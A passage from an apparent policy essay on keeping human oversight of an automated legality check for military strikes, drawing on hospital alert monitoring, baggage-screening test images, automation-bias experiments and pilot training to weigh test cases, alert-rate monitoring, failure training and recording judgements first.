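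The test orders also need replacing, because developers might tune the check to familiar ones or the model might learn to recognise them. The Leapfrog Group gives each hospital a slightly different test for a similar reason. Military lawyers would have to spend time writing new unlawful orders. The system would also need a reliable way to keep test orders from reaching a weapon, a danger that doesn't arise when hospitals test with invented patients.

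### False threats in baggage scans

Airports can test screeners by having X-ray machines add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. A screener who misses the image gets a message immediately. Real weapons are rare, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see, so the added images keep screeners in practice. They also help supervisors identify screeners who miss too many.

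A screener might learn to spot the fake images instead of real weapons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes false items that appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above a laptop. Screeners who rated a sample of the images found visible flaws of this kind in 24 percent of them.

A headquarters could occasionally send its reviewers a made-up proposal for an unlawful strike, labelled "Checked, no objection". Anyone who approved it would learn of the mistake the same day, whereas commanders may never learn that a real strike they approved was unlawful. But a few test strikes can't show how good one reviewer is. If a lawyer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. Reviewing test strikes would also take time away from real ones, so it may be better to use them in an exercise than during a busy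 operation.

### Watching for a drop in alerts

A sudden fall in the number of alerts can reveal a fault without test cases. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, graphed five years of records for 226 alerts at a hospital in Portland, Oregon. One researcher picked out 21 alerts whose counts had changed oddly. Four had malfunctioned, eight had innocent explanations, and the team could not classify the other nine.

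Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed the four malfunctions. One affected an alert that directed doctors to a special form whenever they ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin. The alert used to appear 60 to 100 times a month, but this fell below ten after a routine update to the pharmacy's list let doctors select the drug under a record that did not trigger it.

The researchers also tried a control chart, a statistical method that flags a count far from its average or a long run of counts on one side of it. Of the 226 alerts, 154 had a steady enough history for this. The chart flagged 18 of the 19 odd patterns among them, a reported sensitivity of 95 percent. The patterns had been identified by one researcher reading the graphs, so the figure does not mean that the chart finds 95 percent of faults. It also flagged 44 alerts that had looked normal to that researcher, and somebody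 would have to investigate each one.

Such investigations take a lot of work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes the Mayo Clinic's review of about 1,500 alerts, which involved a team that met every two weeks and a panel of more than 30 specialists. The number of times one alert about infection precautions fired had risen sharply in April 2023, around when the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The team found no fault in the alert's logic.

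Legality checks would probably raise too few objections for anyone to notice a drop quickly. Suppose a check objects to 2 percent of strikes and a headquarters plans 50 a day. It would raise an average of one objection a day, but none on 36 percent of days, even when working perfectly. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only after about five days without an objection. Hospitals have the same problem with small numbers. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, which describes a reminder for shingles vaccination, leaves weekends out of one graph because the reminder appeared too rarely on those days.

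Objections might also fall for a good reason, such as fighting moving from a city into open desert. And a check that has missed surrenders since it was installed will show no drop in objections.

### Training with a machine that fails

People learn more from seeing an aid fail than from hearing that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half the students saw it miss two faults out of ten, while for the others it worked perfectly.

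In the test that followed, the aid missed a fault again. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent overlooked the fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, so the first group had apparently learned more from one failure than from the warning.

But the training did not protect students against a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, about three quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely for missed alarms. A commander who has practised with a crashed legality check may therefore be no better at noticing one that runs on outdated data,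 so exercises would have to include each kind of failure.

Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow a later one. Of the students who had seen no earlier wrong diagnosis, 20 percent followed the one at the end of the session, compared with under 5 percent of those who had seen one at the start. But the two wrong diagnoses were at most about two hours apart, and students' trust in the aid began to recover in between. The experiment does not show whether the lesson would last for months.

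*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both problems affect experts as well as novices. The Berlin experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some of the trained students still made mistakes. Those experiments were also small, and the students had only just learned the task. Failure training needs few enough resources to be worth trying with commanders, but a headquarters should not rely on it alone. It could also backfire if officers who had seen the check fail began to dismiss its warnings.

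### Practice without the automation

A commander who notices a lapse still needs someone who can judge the strike without the automated check. Airlines have the same problem with manual flying skills. Of the 105 pilots who gave Bhana their general views on automation, a third mentioned the loss of these skills. SKYbrary advises airlines to let pilots choose to fly without automation so that they stay competent between simulator sessions.

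This advice rests more on pilots' experience than on measurement. A study for Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, found much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation, but little research on whether they were losing manual skill. More hand-flying would not fix every problem, because some crews also need to understand the automation better. In the Engineering News article *Complacency, complexity pose problems in pilot training*, Michael Bowyer, a trainer at the South African airline Comair, said that poor knowledge of automated systems had contributed to more than 40 percent of accidents between 2001 and 2009.

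After the stall accidents that began in 2009, regulators also changed what pilots must practise in the simulator. A 2013 American rule gave airlines until 2019 to train their pilots in full stalls, upsets and unreliable airspeed readings. Loss-of-control accidents have since become very rare, but airlines were also replacing older aircraft with ones that have automated protections, so it is hard to tell how much the training helped. In 2021, a Royal Aeronautical Society group was still calling for skill-based training and higher standards (Thomas, 2021, *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*).

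The equivalent for a legality check would be regular exercises in which lawyers and planners estimate civilian harm from the original images and reports. Some should begin without notice, since the French investigators criticised simulator sessions in which pilots knew what was coming. The exercises would take working days that a headquarters short of lawyers may not have.

### Recording a judgement first

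Staff can also practise assessing real strikes, without losing the protection, if the software does not show its result at first. A lawyer would record whether the strike seemed lawful and why, and only then see the result. If the lawyer's assessment and the result disagreed, somebody would look again. The result could not lead the lawyer to stop searching early, because the lawyer would not have seen it yet.

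The evidence for having people record their own judgment before they see automated advice is indirect. The West Point cadets chose an answer before they saw the AI's advice, and they seldom switched to wrong advice. But no comparison group saw the advice first, so the order may not have been the reason. When readers in the British breast-screening study worked without the AI's prompts, they found more of the cancers that it had missed. They would presumably have kept most of that advantage if they had recorded their own findings before seeing the prompts.

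People who have committed to an answer may also defend it against a correct objection. A headquarters could require a second lawyer to settle disagreements, but this would cause more delay.

The main drawback is the time required. At ten minutes each, recording a judgement on 200 strikes a day would take more than 33 hours of lawyers' work, while a random sample of 20 would take under three and a half. The sample would show how well the lawyers judge a strike when they know they are working alone, but not how carefully they read the other 180.

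Even so, the records would be useful. If the lawyers began to miss problems that the software caught, they might be losing skill. If they began to object to strikes that the software passed, its checks might have lapsed, and the dates of the disagreements would help investigators work out when.
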